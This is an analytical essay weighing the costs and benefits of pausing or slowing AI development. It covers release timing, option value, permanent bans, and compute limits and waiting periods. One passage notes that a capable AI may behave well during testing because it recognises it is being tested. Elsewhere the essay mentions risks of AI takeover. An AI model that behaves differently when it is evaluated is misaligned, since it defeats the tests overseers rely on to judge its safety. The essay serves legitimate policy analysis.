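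AI can also find flaws in software before attackers do. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. It had begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement did not include how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws. Repair speed matters most because a patch protects nobody until engineers have tested it and users have installed it. An attacker needs only one weak point, and generating possible attacks often takes less effort than testing every patch.

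Attacks are also getting cheaper. Commey cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute of what it cost to run different models through a long test on a practice network. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, GLM 5.2 about $46 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about $1.19. These figures exclude the attacker's time and the cost of getting access to a real target. Defenders can use the cheap models too, but they also have to pay for repairs.

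AlphaFold, a specialised AI system, helped raise the number of proteins with known or predicted structures from about 50,000 to 200 million. Ord thinks this has no direct effect on existential risk, but that faster progress in biology may create new dangers before people can prepare for them. He also worries that chatbots will let more people engineer a pandemic. If one person in a million would release an engineered pathogen given the ability, a group of 10,000 people with that ability has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance.

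Anthropic's tests of Claude on protein binders are encouraging, because a molecule that attaches to a virus may be able to block it. But designing such a molecule on a computer is a long way from having enough doses to stop an outbreak.

AI could also be more dangerous at first and protective only later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some problems will arise before AI can help manage them. For example, a small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it.

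If so, the timing of a pause matters, and the worst time to start one would be when AI already helps attackers a great deal but does not yet help defenders much. Gan models the danger of keeping an AI system at one level while computing power continues to grow. In one scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the laboratory waits, but removes 0.201 afterwards, because the stored compute lets the laboratory pass through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 adds more hazard than it removes. The model treats the sudden catch-up that critics fear as an advantage, but Gan accepts that it could add to the risk if danger grows more than proportionally with speed.

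### When delay helps defenders, and when it helps attackers

Commey mainly considers a laboratory that has finished a model that would help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can keep the model behind a controlled service, give selected defenders access before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Publishing means letting anybody download the model, and it can't be undone.

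Withholding the model delays only people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. States and organised criminals may be able to steal it, copy it or buy access through intermediaries, but a small hospital usually can't. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need an average of 12.6 months to find a substitute and defenders need 17. After a year of withholding, an attacker would have a 61 per cent chance of having one and a defender 50 per cent, so the restriction would give attackers an advantage.

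With other numbers, withholding the model protects people. If defenders would otherwise need eight months on average to get an equivalent and attackers five years, publishing the model adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. Publication also helps amateur attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a model. That can be reason enough to withhold it even when sophisticated attackers already have a substitute.

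Early access for defenders works only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, μ is 1 divided by the average number of years defenders need to install protection, and λ is 1 divided by the average number of years attackers need to find a substitute.

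| Average time for defenders to install protection | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Success with a 3-month head start | Success with a 12-month head start | Success with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

A long head start is nearly useless to defenders who move slowly when attackers move fast. Helping those defenders install patches faster would do much more good than another year's delay.

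In Commey's baseline, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 21 months and then publish with safeguards. The model allowed a head start of at most two years, and Commey warns against treating 21 months as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, the figure for controlled access rose to 32 per cent. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes, or how long defenders take to turn access to an AI model into working protection.

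The model is about releasing an AI system that already exists, so it applies only indirectly to a halt in development. If every developer stops, defenders get no new system, but attackers have none to steal or copy either. If only careful developers stop, attackers may get stronger systems from somebody else while defenders wait. The loss of cyberdefences is therefore a much better argument against a halt by one country than against a worldwide halt.

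### Which defences need stronger AI?

Many useful defences don't depend on frontier AI. Ord is most enthusiastic about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen in waste water before anyone falls ill, and about cleaning indoor air with filters or germicidal light. These would work against natural and engineered diseases, and research on them doesn't help attackers. The first Covid vaccines were made without superintelligence and were ready within about a year, much faster than any earlier vaccine.

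| Defence | Does it need stronger AI than today's? |
|---|---|
| Air filters and germicidal light in shared buildings | No, mainly money and installation |
| Detecting new pathogens in waste water or air | No, mainly sequencing equipment and ordinary analysis |
| Predicting protein structures and designing binders | Often not, since specialised and existing models already do much of this |
| Investigating a cyberattack | Not always, since Hugging Face used an open model |
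| Finding flaws before a stronger hostile AI does | Probably, once attackers have such an AI |
| Preventing great-power war or stopping a hostile superintelligence | Probably, if AI can do it at all |

An estimate of the protection lost to a slowdown should leave out protection that people could have anyway. Suppose advanced AI would remove half the risk from engineered pandemics, and existing tools could achieve half of that reduction. A year's delay would then add 0.0085 percentage points of existential risk, or about 1 in 12,000. The figure would be higher if AI would also prevent wars and unforeseen disasters, but those benefits have the least evidence behind them.

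Still, supporters of a slowdown can't assume that governments will use the time to build the other defences. Many people working on biosecurity expected Covid to cause at least a brief rush of spending on protection against future pandemics. But Ord found the spending disappointing in Britain and even worse in the US.

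## Weigh what can be undone against what cannot

Supporters of a slowdown have a reply that doesn't depend on the exact size of these losses. If a pause turns out to be a mistake, people can end it, but if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to undo it. The two risks therefore differ even if they look equally large today, and someone can favour waiting without relying on a rule that also forbids waiting. Economists have a precise version of this argument, which makes it easier to see when it works.

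### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) traces the idea to a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They considered a government that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. They argued that if the government can't yet assess the costs and benefits, it should be willing to pay something to wait for better information, because clear-cutting the forest can't be undone.

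Suppose that logging would bring in £10 million, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either £4 million or £14 million, with equal chances. The forest's average value is £9 million, so a government that had to decide for good today would log. But if it will learn the forest's true value next year, it can wait, then log if the forest is worth £4 million and preserve it if it is worth £14 million. That plan is worth £12 million on average, £2 million more than logging today. The extra £2 million is the option value, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and it is the most that the government should be willing to lose by waiting.

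Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarizes Arrow and Fisher's conclusion as a reason to slow irreversible conversions, which does not mean ruling them out.

Fisher later set out three conditions for an option value to exist. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, time must be likely to reduce that uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. When all three hold, reversible choices deserve some extra credit. Advanced AI clearly meets the first condition, and extinction, which is irreversible, would meet the third. The second is doubtful, because time alone may not teach anyone how to make superintelligence safe.

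### Sunstein's own precautionary principles

Sunstein accepts this reasoning, even though he complained that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters.

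Extinction caused by AI seems to fall under both. But Sunstein doesn't think irreversibility is enough by itself to justify a special principle, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too. He also warns that precautions can have irreversible effects. Cutting the use of fossil fuels, for example, may increase the use of nuclear power, and companies can't recover the money they spend on new equipment. He therefore prefers the term "irreversibilities", and thinks a regulator has to compare their size and likelihood on every side.

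The climate debate shows how easily people can misapply the idea. People who wanted to postpone cutting emissions argued for "wait and learn", which Sunstein rejects because greenhouse gases build up in the meantime. In the AI debate, it is the cautious side that wants to wait and learn. The choice with the option value is the one that is easier to reverse, which may not be the one that involves doing less.

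Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unique that has no equivalent in money. People mourn an extinct species for this reason, as well as because the loss is large and permanent. Many people would say the same of humanity, and would see its extinction as more than the sum of eight billion deaths. Sunstein adds that unique things aren't infinitely valuable, so humanity's uniqueness is a reason to give extinction extra weight but not to ignore everything else.

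### A worked example

Suppose that people can build superintelligence now or wait and test it first. Let B be the benefit if it goes well and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both compared with a world that never builds it. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if people build now. Building now is worth

(1 − p)B − pL

Waiting has two disadvantages. The pause might become permanent, with a chance q, and only a share d of the benefit is left after the delay. Suppose the test detects every danger, and that people never build a system that fails it. Waiting is then worth

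(1 − q)d(1 − p)B

If p is 10 per cent, L equals B, and d is 0.97, building now is worth 0.8B. Waiting is worth 0.873B if the pause is certain to end, and it remains the better choice until q reaches about 8 per cent.

Setting d at 0.97 assumes a fairly large loss from waiting. A little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so losing 3 per cent of the benefit corresponds to about four years of deaths.

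The answer depends heavily on p. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

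| Chance of catastrophe if people build now | Value of building now | Value of waiting if the pause is certain to end | Waiting is better if the chance of a permanent pause is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96B | 0.95B | Waiting is never better |
| 5% | 0.90B | 0.92B | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.80B | 0.87B | 8.4% |
| 20% | 0.60B | 0.78B | 22.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.49B | 100% |

The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can make sense even if the risk of ruin is only 5 per cent. On these figures, this is true only if people can be almost certain the pause will end.

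The answer also depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with the benefit, and on what people do when the test finds a danger. The example assumes that they give up, but if they could repair the fault without further delay, waiting would be worth (1 − q)dB. The next table keeps p at 10 per cent and d at 0.97, and shows what the chance of a permanent pause must exceed for building now to be better.

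| How bad a catastrophe is | If people abandon a dangerous system | If they repair it |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.03B | Waiting is never better | 7.5% |
| L = B | 8.4% | 17.5% |
| L = 3B | 31% | 38% |
| L = 9B or more | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |

The first row uses Bostrom's lifespans for people now alive, who would lose 40 years in a catastrophe and gain 1,360 if all went well. If people can only abandon a dangerous system, waiting saves each person an average of 4 years (a tenth of 40) but loses them about 37 (3 per cent of 1,360, multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that the system was safe). Someone who counts only those years should therefore build now, even though extinction is irreversible and the test is perfect. But if researchers can repair a dangerous system, waiting also lets people gain the 1,360 years they would otherwise have lost, and becomes worthwhile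 again.

### If the test detects nothing

Now suppose that the test is useless. After the pause, people face exactly the same danger as before, and waiting is worth

(1 − q)d[(1 − p)B − pL]

With the original numbers, this is at most 0.776B, which is less than the 0.8B from building now. Waiting is the worse choice even if the pause is certain to end, because people take the same gamble later and with less to win. Extinction is just as irreversible as it was with a perfect test, so irreversibility can't be what made waiting worthwhile. That came from learning. (There is one exception. If the gamble is so bad that people would do better never to take it, postponing it helps even when they learn nothing.)

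Real tests will fall in between. If the pause is certain to end, waiting is the better choice only if the test detects more than about a quarter of dangerous systems. That threshold rises to 68 per cent if there is a 5 per cent chance that the pause becomes permanent, and to 96 per cent if the chance is 8 per cent.

If a test wrongly rejected one in twelve safe systems and nobody ever corrected the mistakes, those false alarms would cancel the whole advantage of waiting, as would an 8 per cent chance of a permanent pause.

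A capable AI may behave well during testing because it has worked out that people are testing it. This makes the test less likely to detect a danger. It also makes a pause more likely to last, because a cautious regulator could never be sure that a system that passed was safe. Anyone who emphasises deceptive AI as a reason to pause should therefore explain what evidence would justify restarting.

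The government can learn what a redwood forest is worth without cutting any of it down, but AI researchers may need stronger models to learn how such models behave. That is why Bostrom prefers to pause late. A pause has little option value if it stops the work that would produce this information.

### The people who die waiting

Ending a pause won't bring back the people who died during it. If advanced AI would have saved them, the pause caused irreversible harm on an enormous scale. Sunstein would have to agree, since he says that any death is irreversible, and that every other loss is too because time runs in one direction.

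This is a good objection to anyone who says that a pause causes no permanent loss. But it conflates an irreversible loss with an irreversible choice. A government that pauses for a year can't undo the losses from that year, but it can end the pause the next day and stop causing more. After an extinction, there are no more choices. Option value concerns choices, and the deaths during the wait are part of what we give up to keep the option. The worked example already includes them, as the 3 per cent that d leaves out.

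The distinction is less comforting to someone with six months to live, for whom a one-year pause is as permanent as a ban. Waiting keeps options open for humanity as a whole, but not for people who will die during the pause. A government can't truthfully tell them that the decision is reversible, though it can still decide that the pause is right, as it does when it makes patients wait for the results of a drug trial.

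### How a pause could become permanent

In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, the German government suspended operation of its oldest nuclear power stations for three months. Within months it had decided to give up nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. Building a nuclear power station is still legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements. Temporary bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes also remain in place and show no sign of ending.

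Other moratoriums did end, including one on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, so a pause doesn't always become a ban. But an AI pause might, for several reasons. Workers who fear for their jobs and people who dislike change would have a reason to defend it, whatever its original purpose. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. And if chips and methods accumulate during the pause, ending it becomes more frightening each year, which gives governments a reason to extend it.

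Some proposals also accept a permanent moratorium from the start. Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* includes, among the ways to avoid disaster, a moratorium that lasts either indefinitely or until somebody has established guarantees that it is safe to proceed. If nobody can ever provide such guarantees, the second kind would also last indefinitely.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks these fears are badly out of proportion. She thinks AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about it if it is as wonderful as its supporters believe. She compares the critics to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She also finds it odd to run huge risks now to keep the decision away from future people, as though they would be less capable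 of making it.

Grace is right that some pauses that critics call permanent would not be mistakes. If people in 2060 still refuse to build superintelligence because every test shows that it would kill them, they have lost nothing by waiting. So the q in the example should cover only pauses that continue after building has become safe enough. But the history of nuclear power suggests that such mistakes happen. People knew about the technology and still burned coal where they could have used it, and many died from the air pollution.

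A pause is also more likely to collapse than to last for ever if the critics are right about the incentives. They often argue that no worldwide pause could hold, because any country that broke it might become fantastically rich. Governments can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, and the reward for building advanced AI would be far greater. In 2023 one opponent of long pauses guessed that there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date. That estimate covered bans that would end after a few decades as well as permanent ones.

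A forty-year ban is little different from a permanent one for someone who is 50 today, but very different for humanity. Grace's reply therefore works much better for people who care about future generations than for people who care mainly about those now alive.

### What it would take to enforce a long ban

A ban could also last because governments became powerful enough to enforce it. Enormous data centres are hard to hide, but during a long ban dangerous training runs would stop requiring them. If each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing and better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $110,000 after five years, and governments would have to watch everyone with that much money to spend.

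If a ban also stopped research on methods, the same run would still cost about $27 million after five years. But many useful ideas need little computing power, so governments would have to police what researchers write, publish and discuss. A lasting ban would need these restrictions, because a ban on training alone becomes harder to enforce each year.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined how far surveillance could go if a technology that anyone could use threatened civilisation. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch the feed when a computer detected suspicious behaviour. Institutions like these might well outlive their purpose. Decades after reunification, people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west.

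The most serious challenge to the claim that a pause is the reversible choice is that it could lead to a tyranny with perfect surveillance, which might never fall. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, a 4 per cent chance of it in the worked example would be enough to make building now the better choice, even if the pause were otherwise certain to end. That is half the threshold for an ordinary permanent pause.

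However, the danger of permanent tyranny comes from long bans on technology that has become cheap. Inspectors could enforce a one-year limit on a few enormous data centres without making people wear cameras. Building superintelligence could also produce a permanent tyranny if a small group controlled it, so a fair comparison has to include both risks.

### Would the money come back?

Even if the law allowed AI development to restart after a pause, perhaps nobody would pay for it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress has only two basic drivers, better chips and rising investment, and that investment would be hard to revive once it stopped because it depends on momentum and market mood. The essay concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding, and that progress would then depend on chips alone.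 It calls never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

The part about speed is plausible. If compute grows fourfold a year now and chips offer only 1.3 times better value each year, growth that now takes one year would take more than five. A system that is three years away at the present rate would be about 16 years away. At current death rates, nearly 12 per cent of the people alive today would die in that time. In the worked example, with a perfect test and a pause that is certain to end, waiting stops being worthwhile once the delay destroys 11 per cent of the benefit. So a long winter could make waiting the worse choice even without a ban. If the chance of such a winter were only one in two, waiting would still be slightly better.

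But an AI winter can end. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it returned both times. Today's companies also have customers who pay for existing models, which earlier researchers mostly did not. Talk of slowing down has not frightened investors so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion two months after Amodei called for pacing. That is weak evidence of how investors would react to a worldwide ban, which could easily make AI a bad investment for years.

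How easily a pause can be undone also depends on its design. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops work on stronger capabilities and moves the employees who were doing it to alignment and products. The company keeps its staff and income, and it starts training again if other companies don't follow its example.

A pause can use up the option to pause later. In the discussion of *AI pause can be the best course of action*, one critic imagines a campaign that predicts disaster from the next model and fails to stop it, and then nothing terrible happens. The same happens with the two models after that. By the time a dangerous model appears, people no longer take calls for a pause seriously. The critic would rather wait for signs of imminent danger. But those signs may come late. Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within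 the next 6 to 12 months.

### Astronomical waste

Whether extinction outweighs all this depends on whose lives count. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparently overwhelming argument for speed. Our local group of galaxy clusters contains roughly ten trillion stars, and an advanced civilisation might be able to support ten billion people around each. If so, every second of delay in settling these stars loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. The loss would be far greater if many future people could live as computer simulations.

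For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, speeding up technology by one second would therefore seem to do more good than almost any charity, but Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nobody can realistically delay technology by more than decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the total. A 1 per cent chance of extinction loses the same amount on average. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

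(Many people now use "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by extinction, as the forum entry *Astronomical waste* explains. Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay.)

The conclusion changes if only existing people count, and not the trillions who might be born later. Extinction is then bad because it cuts short the lives of people now alive. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, Bostrom thought that preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some of them could, they would have much to gain, but only if the technology arrived before they died, so they would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom therefore thought that people who hold this view should put more emphasis on speed. His recent case for a fairly early launch develops this part of the old paper,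 so he hasn't simply changed his mind.

The ten-million-year figure depends on treating a life in the distant future as just as important as a life now. If people discount the future by only 0.1 per cent a year, reducing the risk from 10 per cent to 9 is worth a delay of about 11 years. At 3 per cent, it is worth about four months. The figure also depends on the questionable assumption that a civilisation that waits ten million years would still want to create the things we value. Neither assumption matters much for a delay of a year or two, which would still be worth accepting for one percentage point less risk unless the discount rate were high.

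But *Astronomical Waste* does not support a permanent ban. Bostrom defines existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, and a ban that kept people on Earth for ever would do that. On his reasoning, such a ban would be almost as bad as extinction, so the view that allows the longest delay also provides one of the strongest arguments against a permanent one.

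### When the difference still favours waiting

A permanent ban and a catastrophe are nearly equally bad both for people who count only existing lives and for people who count every future life, because either outcome loses almost all of an enormous benefit. Before counting deaths during the wait, both groups should therefore accept a pause roughly when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that it becomes permanent. Those deaths weigh heavily against a pause on the first view and negligibly on the second.

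The table below shows this calculation for a one-year pause. It counts only people alive today, uses the actual death rate, and assumes the risk of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent. For simplicity, it treats a permanent ban and a catastrophe as equally bad.

| Chance that the pause becomes permanent | Fall in AI risk needed to justify the pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 1% | 1.6 points |
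| 2% | 2.6 points |
| 5% | 5.5 points |
| 10% | No reduction is enough |

If a one-year pause had even a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, that chance would add more to the expected harm than all the deaths during the year. Critics of a short pause usually focus on the people who would die waiting, but how the pause would end matters more.

The difference between what people can and can't undo therefore answers the paralysis objection, but only for some slowdowns. It supports Anthropic's two-month postponement, which is very unlikely to become permanent because the company can restart whenever it likes and its rivals are still working. It also supports a one-year pause with a fixed end and a serious research programme, provided the research lowers the risk by a percentage point or two.

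It gives much less support to the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence. Ending the ban would require scientific consensus and public support, which might never come even if building superintelligence had become reasonably safe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance that the ban lasts for ever is enough to cancel its benefit. But someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent could support the ban even if it had a 40 per cent chance of lasting for ever, as long as the extra time would remove nearly all of the danger.

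## Test slowdowns that restrict only the dangerous part

A government that fears losing cures could choose a targeted slowdown, which restricts only particular systems or activities, such as using AI to automate AI research. Or it could choose a differential slowdown, which holds back dangerous technology while protective technology continues or speeds up. Either would keep many of the benefits that would be lost in a general pause. Under Steel's test, either would be preferable to a ban if it also met the safety target. But both require someone to separate the dangerous part from the rest, which is difficult.

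### Two ways to sort technologies

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a general method in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Governments usually assess one technology at a time, but the danger from one often depends on which others already exist. An engineered virus is less dangerous if factories can quickly make a vaccine against it. Sandbrink and colleagues recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward three kinds that reduce it:

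- Safety technologies make another technology less likely to cause harm, as tools for inspecting the inside of a model might do for AI.
- Defensive technologies protect people from the harm, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less danger, as wind power does for coal.

Sandbrink and colleagues judge a technology by its effect on total risk, including its effect on the risks from other technologies. Applying this criterion requires predicting what a technology will do and changing when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible.

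In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, asks the simpler question of whether a technology helps people defend themselves more than it helps others attack them. He wants to speed up technologies that do, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He also prefers defences that don't give one government or company power over everyone else. Bostrom's imagined "freedom tags" might pass the test of total risk because they could prevent catastrophes, but they would fail Buterin's test because they would concentrate power in this way.

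Both criteria work well for air filters but badly for frontier AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Amodei expects the same AI systems that could do great harm to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Buterin wasn't sure that speeding up defences would be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that, if liability rules proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, a measure that would not single out dangerous AI.

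### Why AI research is the usual target

Recent proposals mostly try to classify activities instead of technologies, and they single out AI research done by AI. A model that designs drugs speeds up medicine, but a model that does AI research speeds up the development of its successor, which can then do the same for the next one.

Companies already often use new models for AI research before the public can use them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. METR investigated how much this helps Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders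 can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted some of the findings.

Experts disagree about where the acceleration will lead. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take the danger seriously but warn that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits. They want governments to prepare now and restrict later if necessary. In a second article, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five conditions for any intervention:

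- It restricts only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be unreal.
- It doesn't systematically put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

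These conditions exclude most general pauses. Two kinds of restriction on AI research come closer to meeting them.

### Limits on research compute

One approach limits the share of its compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate this with a hypothetical company.

| Use of compute | Share without a limit | Share after reallocation |
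|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI research by AI makes extremely fast progress. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

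Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post, recommends a hard limit on research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that limit, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run. The hard limit is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a misaligned system, and the tax is for social harms that grow gradually.

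A research limit in one country would still reduce that country's lead. Cutting research compute from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold reduction. If Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to about 3.6-fold, and the lead in time from 13 months to six. If copying still closed half of that gap, the US would be about three months ahead instead of six and a half, which would leave little room for a second slowdown.

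Ending the limit all at once could also let a company increase its research compute 4.4-fold almost immediately, because the chips that serve customers can run experiments too. Raising the limit in steps would avoid this jump.

### A waiting period for new models

The other approach delays the use of each new model in AI research without restricting compute. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend it substantially. Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would allow AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

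The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will begin with a 14-day waiting period and may lengthen it later. A waiting period is far more selective than a pause because the company can still use the new model for alignment and security during that time, and the rule doesn't stop hospitals or drug companies from using it.

A waiting period also gives researchers a short pause just after each new model is built, when they may need time most. Bostrom's case for a late pause assumed that this is when people learn fastest about a system.

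Lifland estimated in December 2026 how much later AI would reach two milestones if a waiting period applied throughout the acceleration.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same analysis, Anthropic's six-week postponement of one pre-training run gains only two or three days, because the company continued its research and methods kept improving.

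These figures come from the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI research. In the model, human researchers, AI systems and compute for experiments together produce better methods, which lead to better AI systems that do more of the research. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches each milestone with and without the policy. Because the inputs are uncertain, the forecasters run the model with many combinations of them and report the median delay.

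A much simpler calculation gives similar results. Suppose that a new model would double the speed of research, but the company must wait 14 days to use it. For those 14 days research runs at half the speed it could have reached, so the company loses seven days. If models improve in many small steps, and each step has its own wait, the total delay is approximately

delay = W × ln(v₁/v₀)

Here W is the waiting period, v₀ is the speed of research at the start and v₁ is its speed at the end. A 2.7-fold increase in speed gives a delay of one waiting period, and a 7.4-fold increase gives a delay of two. The simulated delays are close to this pattern. They total about one waiting period by the time AI research is fully automatic and nearly two by the time most white-collar work is.

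The formula also shows why a waiting period can't stop an intelligence explosion. Even if AI made research 100 times faster, a 14-day wait would delay the result by only about nine weeks.

### How far to trust these delays

Lifland calls the estimates for the 60-to-90-day period highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release ten improvements, each too small to count as significant, and never have to wait.

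According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update in December 2025 moved the simulation's median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. The simulation can still be a useful guide to a two-week delay, because the delay is the difference between two versions of the same future, and an error that makes both versions two years late largely cancels out. But an error about how strongly AI speeds up research would still affect the estimated delay, because the waiting period interrupts that speedup.

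METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides a partial check using a few equations. If AI does a fraction f of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f). That multiplier is 2 when f is 50 per cent and 100 when f is 99 per cent. Research speeds up by less than this, because experiments need compute and new ideas become harder to find.

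METR found that the more complex model's conclusions hold up fairly well under this simplification. The date of 99 per cent automation depended most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over the work. That is reassuring about the model's structure, but it doesn't show which inputs are right. In the same note, METR puts 99 per cent automation in about 2032, whereas Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's later findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

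### Too narrow or too wide?

Critics on both sides can object that a narrow restriction hardly makes anyone safer, or that one wide enough to matter still forgoes the benefits of AI, because it delays the systems that would have cured diseases.

Häggström complains that the offer of a 14-day wait is too narrow, and it leaves him almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because the company would keep working with its older models during each wait.

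The next table gives estimates for the other side of the dilemma. They use the same low and high shares as the earlier estimate for a one-year halt, and assume that delaying the AI delays medical benefits by the same amount of time.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 5,000 to 370,000 |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 70,000 to 3.4 million |
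| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 270,000 to 19 million |
| 15 per cent limit on research compute | 1 year | 0.9 million to 45 million |

The dilemma is therefore real but weaker than it sounds, because a short delay does little good but also little harm. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent, a one-year pause that is certain to end must lower it by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A four-week delay must lower it by only about 0.05 points. Häggström has shown that 14 days is far from enough, which is a reason to do more rather than to reject the 14 days.

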